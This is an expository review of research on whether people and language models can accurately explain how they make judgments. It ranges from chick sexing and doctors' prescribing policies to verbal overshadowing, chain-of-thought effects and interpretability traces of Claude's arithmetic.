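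Carlson and colleagues (2023) addressed part of this problem in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with what their choices revealed. The reports correlated strongly with the choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers experimentally shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed to match. People were therefore not just reciting a fixed self-image, although they could have noticed the change from their own choices.

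In the same experiments, people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to give biased accounts of how much they wanted to benefit others. Choosing a home to rent gives people little reason to flatter themselves, so the results for homes may not apply to choices that do.

Participants' accuracy in the Morris studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, because a correlation based on nine attributes is imprecise. The researchers could not predict who would be accurate. None of the measures they tried, which included a test of attention, a test of reasoning and several questionnaires, had a reliable relationship with accuracy. One of the questionnaires asked people how much insight they feel they have into themselves, so asking people whether they know themselves well is a poor way to find those who do.

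Experts did not expect the choosers to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average weight correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Their prediction that 36% of people would name the right method was almost exactly right, so they were not pessimistic about everything.

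### Why the results of 1977 and 2025 differ

Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows for accurate reports of why people chose a home. Size and kitchen quality are plausible reasons for the choice, and participants saw both in a labelled table a hundred times. The researchers then asked what had mattered and gave them a list that contained the right answers. Shoppers explaining their choice of stockings had no such list, and the real influence was something few people would think of as a reason. The instruction to pay attention probably also helped, and Nisbett and Wilson had left open whether such instructions might make people more accurate.

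The choosers' advantage over observers is harder to reconcile with the theory, and the scoring method explains part of the difference between the studies. Nisbett and Bellows compared averages, which remove the personal differences that only the readers could have known about. They also had only one rating of each quality from each reader, which is far too little data to estimate that reader's own weights. Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each person, so they could tell that one person cared about traffic and another did not, and then check whether each of them knew it.

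The results also concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues did not test whether people knew about influences outside the table, such as which side of the screen a home appeared on. They placed the homes on random sides and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also removed those who most resembled the stocking shoppers. A woman could know exactly how much she cares about kitchens without knowing that she tends to pick the home on the right.

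Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two approaches. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give to different attributes, in ways they would find hard to predict. A researcher could add such cues and test whether people report the change. If they did, their general ideas about themselves would not easily explain their reports.

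## Experts asked to explain their perception and judgment

Almost anyone can choose a home to rent, as Morris and colleagues' participants did, but expert judgments take months or years to learn. If experts can't explain how they make these judgments, novices have to learn mostly by practice. The standard example is chick sexing. Egg producers don't want to feed male chicks, so hatcheries separate the sexes within hours of hatching, weeks before the birds look different. A sexer opens the chick's vent, examines a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second, and puts the bird in the male or female tray.

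Professional chicken sexers can sort 1,000 chicks an hour by sex and get more than 98% right. According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), they claim that in many cases they have no idea how they do it. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats one sexer's story of a colleague who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

### A rule for sexing chicks

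Chick sexers can explain some of how they tell males from females, contrary to the legend that they can't. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work, then asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. In the circled areas, they noticed that the genital bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was how to tell the sexes apart. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

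Carlson knew where to look, although he did not give a complete rule. This helped a great deal, since Biederman had studied the same pictures on and off for almost twenty years without working out the difference.

The researchers then tested the rule on 36 students and staff who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone judged the 18 pictures twice, and guessing would get half right. Between the two rounds, about half the people spent roughly a minute reading a one-page instruction sheet, which explained where to find the bead and compared the male's to a ball or a watermelon. They improved from 60.5% to 84% correct, while the others went from 59% to 54%, so practice alone did not help.

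Five professional chick sexers scored only 72% on the same pictures, but a minute's reading had not made the novices better at sexing chicks than the professionals. The pictures came from a set of articles illustrating rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen pictures of this kind before. With a live chick, a sexer can also squeeze the bead to make its shape clearer.

Before instruction, novices' mistakes on the pictures correlated only weakly with professionals' mistakes (0.21). After instruction, the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the professionals were relying on much the same feature the novices had been taught. Some of the shared mistakes came from the photographs, though. In one, the camera angle made a female's concave bead look convex, and all five professionals classified it as male. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested the rule on the same pictures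 they had used to find it, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works on new ones.

The rule does not cover everything sexers know. They estimated that they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but years to learn all the rare types, whose bead shape can be hard to see. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. The colleague who saw nothing yet knew the chick was a cockerel may have been looking at a rare type.

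### Comparing stated weights with decisions

Many expert judgments depend on several pieces of information, which psychologists call cues. In judgment analysis, a researcher might describe 100 patients to a doctor, using the same set of cues for each, and ask how likely she would be to prescribe a certain drug. The researcher then fits a linear model to her answers. Like Morris and colleagues' standard model of choices between homes, it treats each answer as a weighted sum of the cues.

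The fitted weights minimize the sum of the squared differences between the model's ratings and hers. If the cues are on a common scale, a cue with a larger weight changes her ratings more. Researchers call the set of weights her policy and compare it with the weights she states, which they often get by asking her to divide 100 points among the cues.

The model describes how her ratings vary with the cues and is not meant to describe her thoughts. A plain sum can also miss part of the pattern. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, and found that in both brokers' ratings the effect of one factor often depended on another. Slovic hoped the method would give experts insight into their own thinking.

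A classic 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the importance of the few major ones. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries's 1995 thesis on British general practitioners, describes the same pattern in later studies.

| Cue | Weight fitted to her decisions | Weight she states |
|---|---|---|
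| Cholesterol | 60 | 30 |
| Family history | 30 | 25 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 20 |
| Age | 5 | 15 |
| Body weight | 0 | 10 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91 because she ranks the cues in roughly the right order. But she gives cholesterol half its actual weight and assigns 45 points to three cues whose actual weights total 10. A trainee who followed her stated weights would often prescribe differently from her.

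Real experts and students vary more than this. In the studies that Harries reviewed, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was as low as 0.2 in one study and ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across the groups in another. Harries calls people's insight into their policies moderate, which seems fair. The stated weights predict people's judgments less well than the fitted weights do, even for new cases.

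Some doctors knew they followed policies that an outsider might not have guessed. Evans, Harries and Dennis found that most doctors were less likely to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to smokers, even though smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Harries reports that doctors stated this policy openly and explained that they withheld the drug to persuade patients to give up smoking.

### Which cues experts really use

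People also say they use more cues than the models show. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants said they had used all four cues, but only 26% seemed to have done so. The doctors in Harries's study had 12 or 13 cues, but on average only four measurably influenced them.

Part of this discrepancy may come from the statistics. Researchers usually count a cue as used if its weight differs significantly from zero. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, points out that a weight can fail this test just because the judge rated too few cases. In one worked example with 30 cases, a cue had a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146. The ratio is 1.83, below the 2.07 the test requires, so a researcher would record the cue as unused. But even if the true weight were 0.267, a study of this size would miss it 58% of the time.

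In a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, seven livestock judges rated breeding pigs from written descriptions and from photographs. The judges appeared to use an average of 10.1 of the 11 cues when they rated 128 descriptions, but only 0.9 when they rated eight photographs twice each. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to the way features occur together in real pigs. Beckstead replies that many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to the ratings of the descriptions, and that 16 ratings were too few for the statistical test to detect these relationships. A judge who said she had looked at ten features of the pigs in the photographs could therefore have been right.

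Better statistics would not remove the whole gap, because people also underestimate their major cues, which easily pass the statistical test. To look for other explanations, Harries gave 30 doctors a version of the task where they had to choose which facts about a patient to see. The importance they had assigned to each fact corresponded more closely to how often they looked it up than to how much it changed their decisions. A doctor may check every patient's blood pressure, rarely find that it makes a difference, and still call it important. She would be right that she attends to blood pressure but would overstate its effect on her decisions, much as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict.

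Doctors may also describe how they think they ought to decide rather than how they do. Harries found that doctors' stated policies were more alike than their decisions, which would make sense if they had learned from similar textbooks but came to decide differently in practice.

### Recognising one's own policy

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty gave students an easier task than dividing 100 points among a dozen cues. They fitted a policy to each student's judgments, then showed each student the whole group's policies and asked them to pick out their own. In their 1989 study, 7 of 11 students succeeded, which they called "an astonishing degree of insight". In 1992, 35 of 77 did. Both results are far better than guessing would produce, although in the earlier study the weights students stated had matched the fitted weights poorly. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may know their policies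 without knowing how to express them, or that researchers don't know how to measure what people know.

The students had some help, because Reilly and Doherty replaced every weight that was not statistically significant with a zero, and most students said they had looked for the pattern of zeros. They were therefore recognising which cues they had ignored, and might have failed to tell apart policies that used the same cues. Beckstead objects that the zeros depended partly on the researchers' choice of significance threshold. A more lenient threshold would have produced fewer zeros and perhaps fewer successes.

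Harries repeated the test with general practitioners, on average ten months after they made their decisions. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights and chose the three they thought most likely to be theirs, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart, and seven of them ranked it first. For drugs to prevent migraine, 12 of 30 included it. Only one of eight recognised their policy for prescribing hormone replacement therapy.

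The doctors' success at recognising their policies had no clear relationship to how well they had stated their weights. If they had known their policies well but lacked a way to state them, we might expect even those whose stated weights were poor to be very good at recognition. They also did not recognise their stated policies more often than their fitted ones. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports the same result for 32 doctors.

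A doctor with only a rough idea of her policy could choose the charts closest to that idea and often be right. Harries concluded that recognition showed no more self-knowledge than the stated weights had. An observer control would help settle this by having a colleague who had read only the doctor's stated weights try to find her fitted chart among the twelve. If he did as well as she did, her success would be no evidence that she knew more than she had said.

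### Turning explanations into instructions

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether someone else can use it. In a 1983 study by Ekegren, people described their judgment policies well enough for others to reproduce their judgments. Mathews and colleagues (1989) had people learn a set of rules implicitly and write instructions for partners. The partners did better than chance and improved as the instructions did, but never did as well as the learners. The learners had therefore put some, but not all, of what they knew into words.

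Organisations that train surgeons, pilots or teachers try to learn more from their experts by using cognitive task analysis. In this family of methods, interviewers take experts through particular cases and ask what they noticed, what they decided and what else they considered. Analysts then turn the answers into something a novice or a computer can follow, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules.

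Advocates of these methods often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decision steps when they describe what they do. Any such percentage depends on the list of steps researchers score against. If the list combines several surgeons' answers, one surgeon can lose marks for omitting a step she never takes. If it comes from longer interviews with the same surgeons, they did eventually state the missing steps, and the percentage measures only how incomplete their unaided descriptions were. In either case, it does not measure how much of their expertise experts cannot put into words.

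### Instructions from experts and from a language model

A language model can now study what experts do and write instructions based on it, without interviewing them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. It used conversations between tutors and children in the first five grades of American schools. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2, and was paired with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

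The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract how expert teachers think. It produced an eight-step guide. For comparison, it also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another that used the conversations but was restricted to exactly three steps. The experts' own account came from earlier research by Wang and colleagues, who used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors and develop a three-step framework.

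Cho and colleagues then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. Each person saw three example conversations, with or without one of the guides, and wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much the experts' replies outscored the novices' on average, so a lower number is better.

| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Experts' lead |
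|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three-step guide, from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' three-step framework | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's eight-step guide, from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide beat the experts' framework by about half a point, a statistically significant difference. The novices who used it scored about the same as the experts, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups performed equally well.

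The paper's title claims more than this. The difference in caring, 0.82, made up about four fifths of the advantage over the experts' framework, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. In the eight-step guide, tutors are supposed to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies written with it opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the guide that GPT-4o produced without conversations.

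The four experts seem to have been able to say that tutors should encourage children, since their framework includes "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student", though only as entries in long menus of strategies and intentions. Tutors using the framework have to classify the error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it, so it reads more like a scheme for analysing replies than advice to a beginner. A guide that GPT-4o wrote from the same conversations, but limited to three steps, did no better than the experts' framework. The form of the instructions therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as who wrote them.

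A related experiment supports this reading. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, using various guides. Its replies scored about as well overall with general tips from a college's web page on "Positive Ways of Correcting Students" as with the eight-step guide. The eight-step guide produced more useful replies, though, so GPT-4o had learned something about mathematics tutoring from the conversations. But people had evidently been able to write down much of what else makes a good reply.

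The scores also call for some caution, because GPT-4o both wrote the guides and marked the replies. Another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results. Eight experienced tutors scored a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, though more closely on caring (a correlation of 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). No child received the novices' replies, so nobody knows whether the warmer ones would have helped children learn.

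A guide can work without describing how experts think. GPT-4o inferred the guide's steps from what experts wrote, and an expert may begin with "Great try" out of habit and never consider it a step. Cho and colleagues measured whether the guides helped people, not whether they accurately describe expert tutoring.

### Unstated and unstatable knowledge

An expert may fail to explain something because she can't put it into words or because nobody asked her in the right way. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes a test of self-insight as a comparison between two attempts to recover a person's policy for making judgments, one using statistics and the other by asking the person. If the two results disagree, the person may lack insight, the statistical model may be wrong, or the question may be a poor one.

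Experts who seem unable to explain a skill may be able to when asked a better question. None of the sexers remembered seeing a simple diagram of the bead during training, because their teachers had them sort live chicks and then checked the results. Yet the main rule fits on one page. A failure to explain is harder to interpret, because the researcher may not have asked the right question. The catchers studied by Reed and colleagues are more convincing evidence of a real inability, because they often chose a wrong description of their gaze even when the right one was among the options.

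Sexers' knowledge of the rare types of chick may be somewhere in between. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that novices could learn these types much faster from an album of pictures than by waiting years for them to turn up. A sexer who could pick out the right picture when asked would have explicit knowledge of the type, even if she found it as hard to describe as a face or a wine.

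## Experiments on whether putting a skill into words changes it

Most people recognise faces far better than they can describe them. In 1990 two psychologists reported that describing a face can make people worse at recognising it later, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Other studies looked for similar effects in wine tasting, golf and problem solving. The results matter for research that relies on self-reports, because asking people how they do something may change how they do it.

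### Describing a bank robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some wrote a description of the robber while others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at eight photographs, which always included the robber, and either chose one as the robber or said he was not there. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% chose the right man, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

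This drop of 25 percentage points became a standard example in psychology textbooks, but later studies generally found smaller effects, and some found none. Francis argued in 2012 that the published studies contained too many significant results for such small samples, which suggested that researchers had not published their nonsignificant results.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, settled whether the effect exists by having 31 laboratories register their plans in advance and repeat the experiment with the original video and photographs. The protocol mistakenly had people describe the robber straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes, when the crossword should have come first. Jonathan Schooler had checked the protocol and missed the error, as he admits in *Turning the Lens* (Schooler, 2014). Before anyone had analysed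 the results, the organisers arranged a second round in the intended order, which 22 of the laboratories completed.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Time from video to description | none | 20 minutes |
| Time from description to line-up | 20 minutes | none |
| Chose the robber after listing countries and capitals | 55% | 54% |
| Chose the robber after describing him | 51% | 38% |
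| Estimated drop, in percentage points | 4.0 | 16.3 |
| 95% confidence interval for the drop | 0.9 to 7.2 | 12.1 to 20.5 |

In the second round, every laboratory found that describing the robber made people less likely to identify him. In the first round, ten laboratories found a difference in the opposite direction, and no laboratory's result was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Someone who only counted successful replications would have concluded that the effect was not real. The main limitation is that all 53 experiments used the same robber and photographs, so they can't show how much the effect varies from face to face.

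Changing the order altered two delays at once, and either could explain the difference between the rounds. Describing a face may do more harm once the memory has begun to fade, or the harm may wear off within 20 minutes of the description. If fading memory is the explanation, most police cases would be affected, because witnesses rarely describe a criminal within seconds of the crime. If the harm wears off that quickly, few would be, because witnesses rarely see a line-up immediately after giving a description.

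### Why describing a face might hurt

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally suggested that people recode the face into words and later confuse their description with what they saw. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) cites some support for this. In one study, recognition suffered most when people had to fill 25 lines with description even if they felt they were guessing, which presumably led them to invent details. But many studies have found no relationship between the quality of people's descriptions and their success at recognising the face. People also did worse at recognising a face after describing a different face, or even a car. The car result is hard to explain as confusion between the description and the face, because a description of a car contains no facial details.

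Results like these led Schooler to propose that describing something changes how people process what they see. We normally recognise a face as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and we may still be focusing on features when we look at the line-up. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without asking for any description. They showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an S built from Js. People who named the small letters were then worse than a control group at identifying the robber, and people who named the large letters were better. A temporary shift in processing would also explain why describing a face had a larger effect when the line-up came immediately afterwards. However, Chin and Schooler concede that hardly anyone had directly measured whether describing a face causes such a shift.

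Clare and Lewandowsky suggested a simpler explanation in 2004: describing a face makes people more cautious. Someone who struggled to describe the robber may decide her memory is poor and say he is not in the line-up, which is a mistake only if he is there. In their experiment, people who had described the robber did better than others when the line-up did not include him. The replications fit this explanation too, because when people who had described the robber made errors, they were less likely than others to have chosen the wrong man. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because some studies found verbal overshadowing even when people had to choose a face.

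The original experiment and its replications can't separate caution from a worse memory, because the robber was in every line-up. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, repeated both versions and included tests without him. The results are easiest to follow in two experiments, each with almost 1,200 students, in which people saw a single photograph and said whether it was the robber. A standard measure of how well someone can tell the robber from an innocent man is

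d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people say yes to the robber, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes to an innocent man. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people only become more cautious, both rates fall and d′ should stay about the same, but if they get worse at telling the men apart, d′ falls.

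| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described him immediately | 57% | 18% | 1.09 |
| Control group | 65% | 29% | 0.94 |
| Described him after 20 minutes | 43% | 17% | 0.78 |
| Control group | 68% | 25% | 1.14 |

People who had described the robber said yes less often in both experiments. Their ability to recognise him was worse only when they had described him after 20 minutes. Describing him immediately gave a small advantage that was not statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern with line-ups. The 4-point drop in the first round of replications may therefore be mostly due to caution, while the 16-point drop probably includes a loss of ability.

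Wilson and colleagues think the loss comes from vaguer descriptions. People who described the robber after 20 minutes mentioned fewer features that distinguished him from the other men. When 128 students who had not seen the video tried to find him from a written description, 14% succeeded with an immediate description and 3% with a delayed one, compared with about 13% expected from guessing. A delayed description could therefore mislead a witness who relied on it. But this experiment didn't test whether witnesses rely on their descriptions, and it doesn't explain how describing a car could do harm. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations, which seems likely.

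### Wine, mushrooms and golf

If describing a face replaces a rich perception with a poor account of it, describing should do the most harm to people who perceive much more than they can say. Melcher and Schooler tested this in 1996 by having people taste a wine, either describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from several others. Describing the wine made it harder to recognize only for regular drinkers with no training. Trained tasters had the words for what they noticed, and people who didn't drink wine noticed little that they couldn't describe.

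Regular drinkers may differ from the other groups in many ways, so in 2004 Melcher and Schooler trained their own participants on mushrooms. Some learned to recognise them by sight, and others learned concepts for classifying them. Later, describing a mushroom made the first group worse at recognising it and tended to help the second.

These findings are less secure than the one about the robber, because the large replication project tested only the robbery video. Schooler says his early experiments with insight problems, analogies, music and maps produced the effect more easily than his later ones. He is reluctantly inclined to think something unconventional may be going on. He also gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that small studies attract attention when chance has exaggerated their results.

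Unlike recognising a wine, typing and catching require movement. *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (Flegal and Anderson, 2008) tested whether describing a movement makes people worse at it. Eighty golfers practised an unusual putt until they hit the target three times in a row. Half then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they did it, while the others rated how pleasant various words were. Everyone then putted until they again hit the target three times in a row.

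Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting took twice as many putts as those who had rated words, and did no better than the less skilled golfers. Describing the putt had no measurable effect on the less skilled golfers.

The doubling sounds more dramatic than it probably was, because the researchers counted putts until three successes in a row. If a golfer has the same chance p of success on every putt, the average number she needs is

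(1 + p + p²) / p³

If five minutes of writing lowered a golfer's success rate from 60% to 45%, she would need about eighteen putts to finish instead of about nine. That is a considerable loss, but her success rate would have fallen by a quarter, not by half. The experiment had only 20 golfers in each group, and even the better ones were of intermediate skill, so it provides little evidence about professionals.

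The golfers may have kept thinking about the movements they had just described. Beilock, Carr and colleagues found in 2002 that experienced golfers putted worse when they had to pay attention to one part of their swing, while novices did better when they paid attention to what they were doing. Toner, Montero and Moran explain in *Perils of Automaticity* that conscious attention can disrupt movements that practice has made automatic. Stress can make experienced athletes pay more attention to their technique, which may be one reason they choke under pressure.

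But Flegal and Anderson can't tell whether lingering attention caused the damage. Intensive use of memory for facts might instead temporarily suppress the system that controls practised movements. If so, describing a putt should also harm other skills the golfer had practised in the same session, but they did not test this.

### Saying thoughts aloud and explaining them

Ericsson and Simon, who recommended having people think aloud while they work, thought the effect of speaking depends on what the person is asked to say. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head may already be thinking "four sixes are twenty-four". Saying this aloud should slow her down but leave the sequence of her thoughts unchanged. If a researcher asks why she started with the units, she has to find a reason, and it may be one she was not thinking about. The question then adds a step to her thinking and may change what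 she does next.

Ericsson (2002) applied this distinction to verbal overshadowing. Participants in the replications had to describe all of the robber's facial features and keep going for the full five minutes, rather than say whatever came to mind. The golfers had to record every detail, however insignificant it seemed. So neither result contradicts the claim that ordinary thinking aloud is harmless.

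The best evidence for that claim is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Describing or explaining what one was doing improved performance on average, perhaps because people who have to explain a step may notice a mistake they would otherwise have missed. Asking people to explain what they are doing can therefore change how they do it without making them worse at it, and a researcher who looked only for worse performance could miss the change.

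Effects in opposite directions can also average to zero. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, which are usually solved by a sudden idea rather than step-by-step reasoning, but not at analytic problems. In a 2002 study by Kim, thinking aloud made East Asian Americans worse at reasoning problems but did not affect European Americans in the same way. Chin and Schooler suggest that speaking led the East Asian Americans to think more analytically than they normally did. Even when thinking aloud changes nothing, what people say may be incomplete, because they can only voice thoughts they are aware of.

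Asking people to explain a skill can change how they perform it, so a self-report can be wrong for a reason that has little to do with how well they know themselves. A golfer who explains her stroke while putting might truthfully say that she is controlling the angle of her wrists, but she may be doing so only because a researcher asked her to explain. Her report would then be accurate about that putt but wrong about how she normally plays, much as Russell's speakers used one tongue position in conversation and another on request. A researcher can check for this by comparing her putting with and without the request. If it differs, the report may not describe her usual technique. Her technique could still have changed even if she putts equally well both times.

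A description can be accurate even if giving it harms performance. Flegal and Anderson had golfers write about putts they had already made, then measured how well they putted afterwards. The descriptions could have been entirely correct about the earlier putts.

### Models that write before they answer

A language model's chain of thought is in some ways like thinking aloud, though the model also uses it as scratch paper. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain of thought hurts models' performance on the kinds of task where verbal thinking hurts people's. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, they adapted six psychological experiments and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in writing first.

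One task used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that determine which strings of letters are permitted. A simple grammar might require a T, then any number of Ps, then an X, so it would permit TPX and TPPPX but not TPSX. The experiment used more complicated grammars. People can learn to recognise permitted strings without being able to say how, and some studies, though not all, have found that they do worse when told to look for rules.

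Liu and colleagues created 4,400 problems from 100 grammars. In each problem, the models received 15 strings that followed a grammar and had to classify a new string as following it or not. Half of the new strings broke the grammar because of a single changed letter, so guessing would get 50% right.

| Model | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
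| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Most of the models did worse with chain of thought. GPT-4o's score fell by 23 points, which is better evidence than the paper's more striking 36.3-point drop, because the larger figure compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94% by answering directly.

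Chain of thought also hurt all six models that Liu and colleagues tested on recognising faces. Models learning labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions needed up to 331% more rounds of practice with chain of thought. It did not consistently hurt performance on the other three tasks. It generally helped models spot logical contradictions, perhaps because they have more knowledge of formal logic than the people in the original study. It also helped them weigh many features of a set of options, which people may do badly because they can't hold so many facts in mind. It made little difference to judgments about tilting glasses of water, where people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words.

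The human experiments therefore helped predict where chain of thought would do harm, but not reliably. The similar results don't show that models and people fail for the same reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that language describes simple, broad patterns well but complex grammars and fine differences between faces badly. A model that reasons in writing might therefore settle on a rule that is too simple. Accuracy scores can't confirm this, because they don't show how the model reached its answers.

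Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, and many now reason before answering by default. Later studies show that written reasoning can still make performance worse, but they used other tasks, so they don't establish whether this still happens with artificial grammars. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple operations with letters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse in its thinking mode when given one example, while Gemma4-31B scored nearly the same in both modes on four tasks it had almost mastered. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt with some questions about physics and the scope of words.

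The amount of reasoning also seems to matter. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. That pattern alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because models may write more when a problem is hard. However, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that limiting the length of the reasoning reduced errors on questions about what other people believe. The models in that study also often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for reasons to justify one, so their written reasoning partly defended an answer rather than producing it.

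Written reasoning can also mislead researchers about how a model answers without it. Suppose GPT-4o accepts a string without written reasoning, and a researcher then asks it to work through the same string step by step. It may state a rule and use it to reach the second answer, but the rule need not have played any part in the first. On Liu and colleagues' grammar problems, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between the two methods, so its answers must have differed on at least 23% of the strings.

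## Language models' explanations checked against their internal mechanisms

To check whether a model has explained an answer accurately, researchers need a record of the computation that produced it, much as Russell needed X-rays to check what phoneticians said about vowels. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made such a record for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their examples was a sum most people could do in their heads.

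### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

When the researchers asked for 36 + 59, Claude answered 95, using two pathways at the same time. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a sum near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the first pathway didn't need to be precise.

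When the researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same two pathways, so the trace and the explanation concern the same answer.

The explanation is partly right. Claude did use the sum of 6 and 9, because it has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. But the researchers found no sign of carrying, and Claude used the rough estimate instead. Even the correct part is poor evidence of grounding, since anyone who learned addition at school could have written it.

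Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain and to add in different ways. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add because training adjusts the network until it predicts the right answers. No text describes the method this produces. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, meaning internal structures that guide their behaviour without being stored as explicit rules. Claude's way of adding seems to fit that description.

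### How researchers traced the sum

The record is an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal components influenced one another and the answer. The network's own neurons are hard to use for this because each one takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million components called features, and only a few are active at a time. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. To make the graph, the researchers ran a prompt, calculated how strongly the active features affected each other and the output, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

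The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph implied. One test used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 + 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if this feature supplies the last digit.

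An attribution graph is much less complete than an X-ray of a tongue. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. Even in those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words. Claude might therefore carry a 1 in a part of the computation that the graph doesn't cover.

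Studies of other models make it less likely that carrying is the main method. *ADAG* (2026) traced how Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B computes 18 + 24, and found one group of components that was active for sums near 42 and another that was active for even sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes models as placing numbers along a helix and adding them somewhat like angles on a clock face. The two papers may be describing similar methods, because a position on a helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit.

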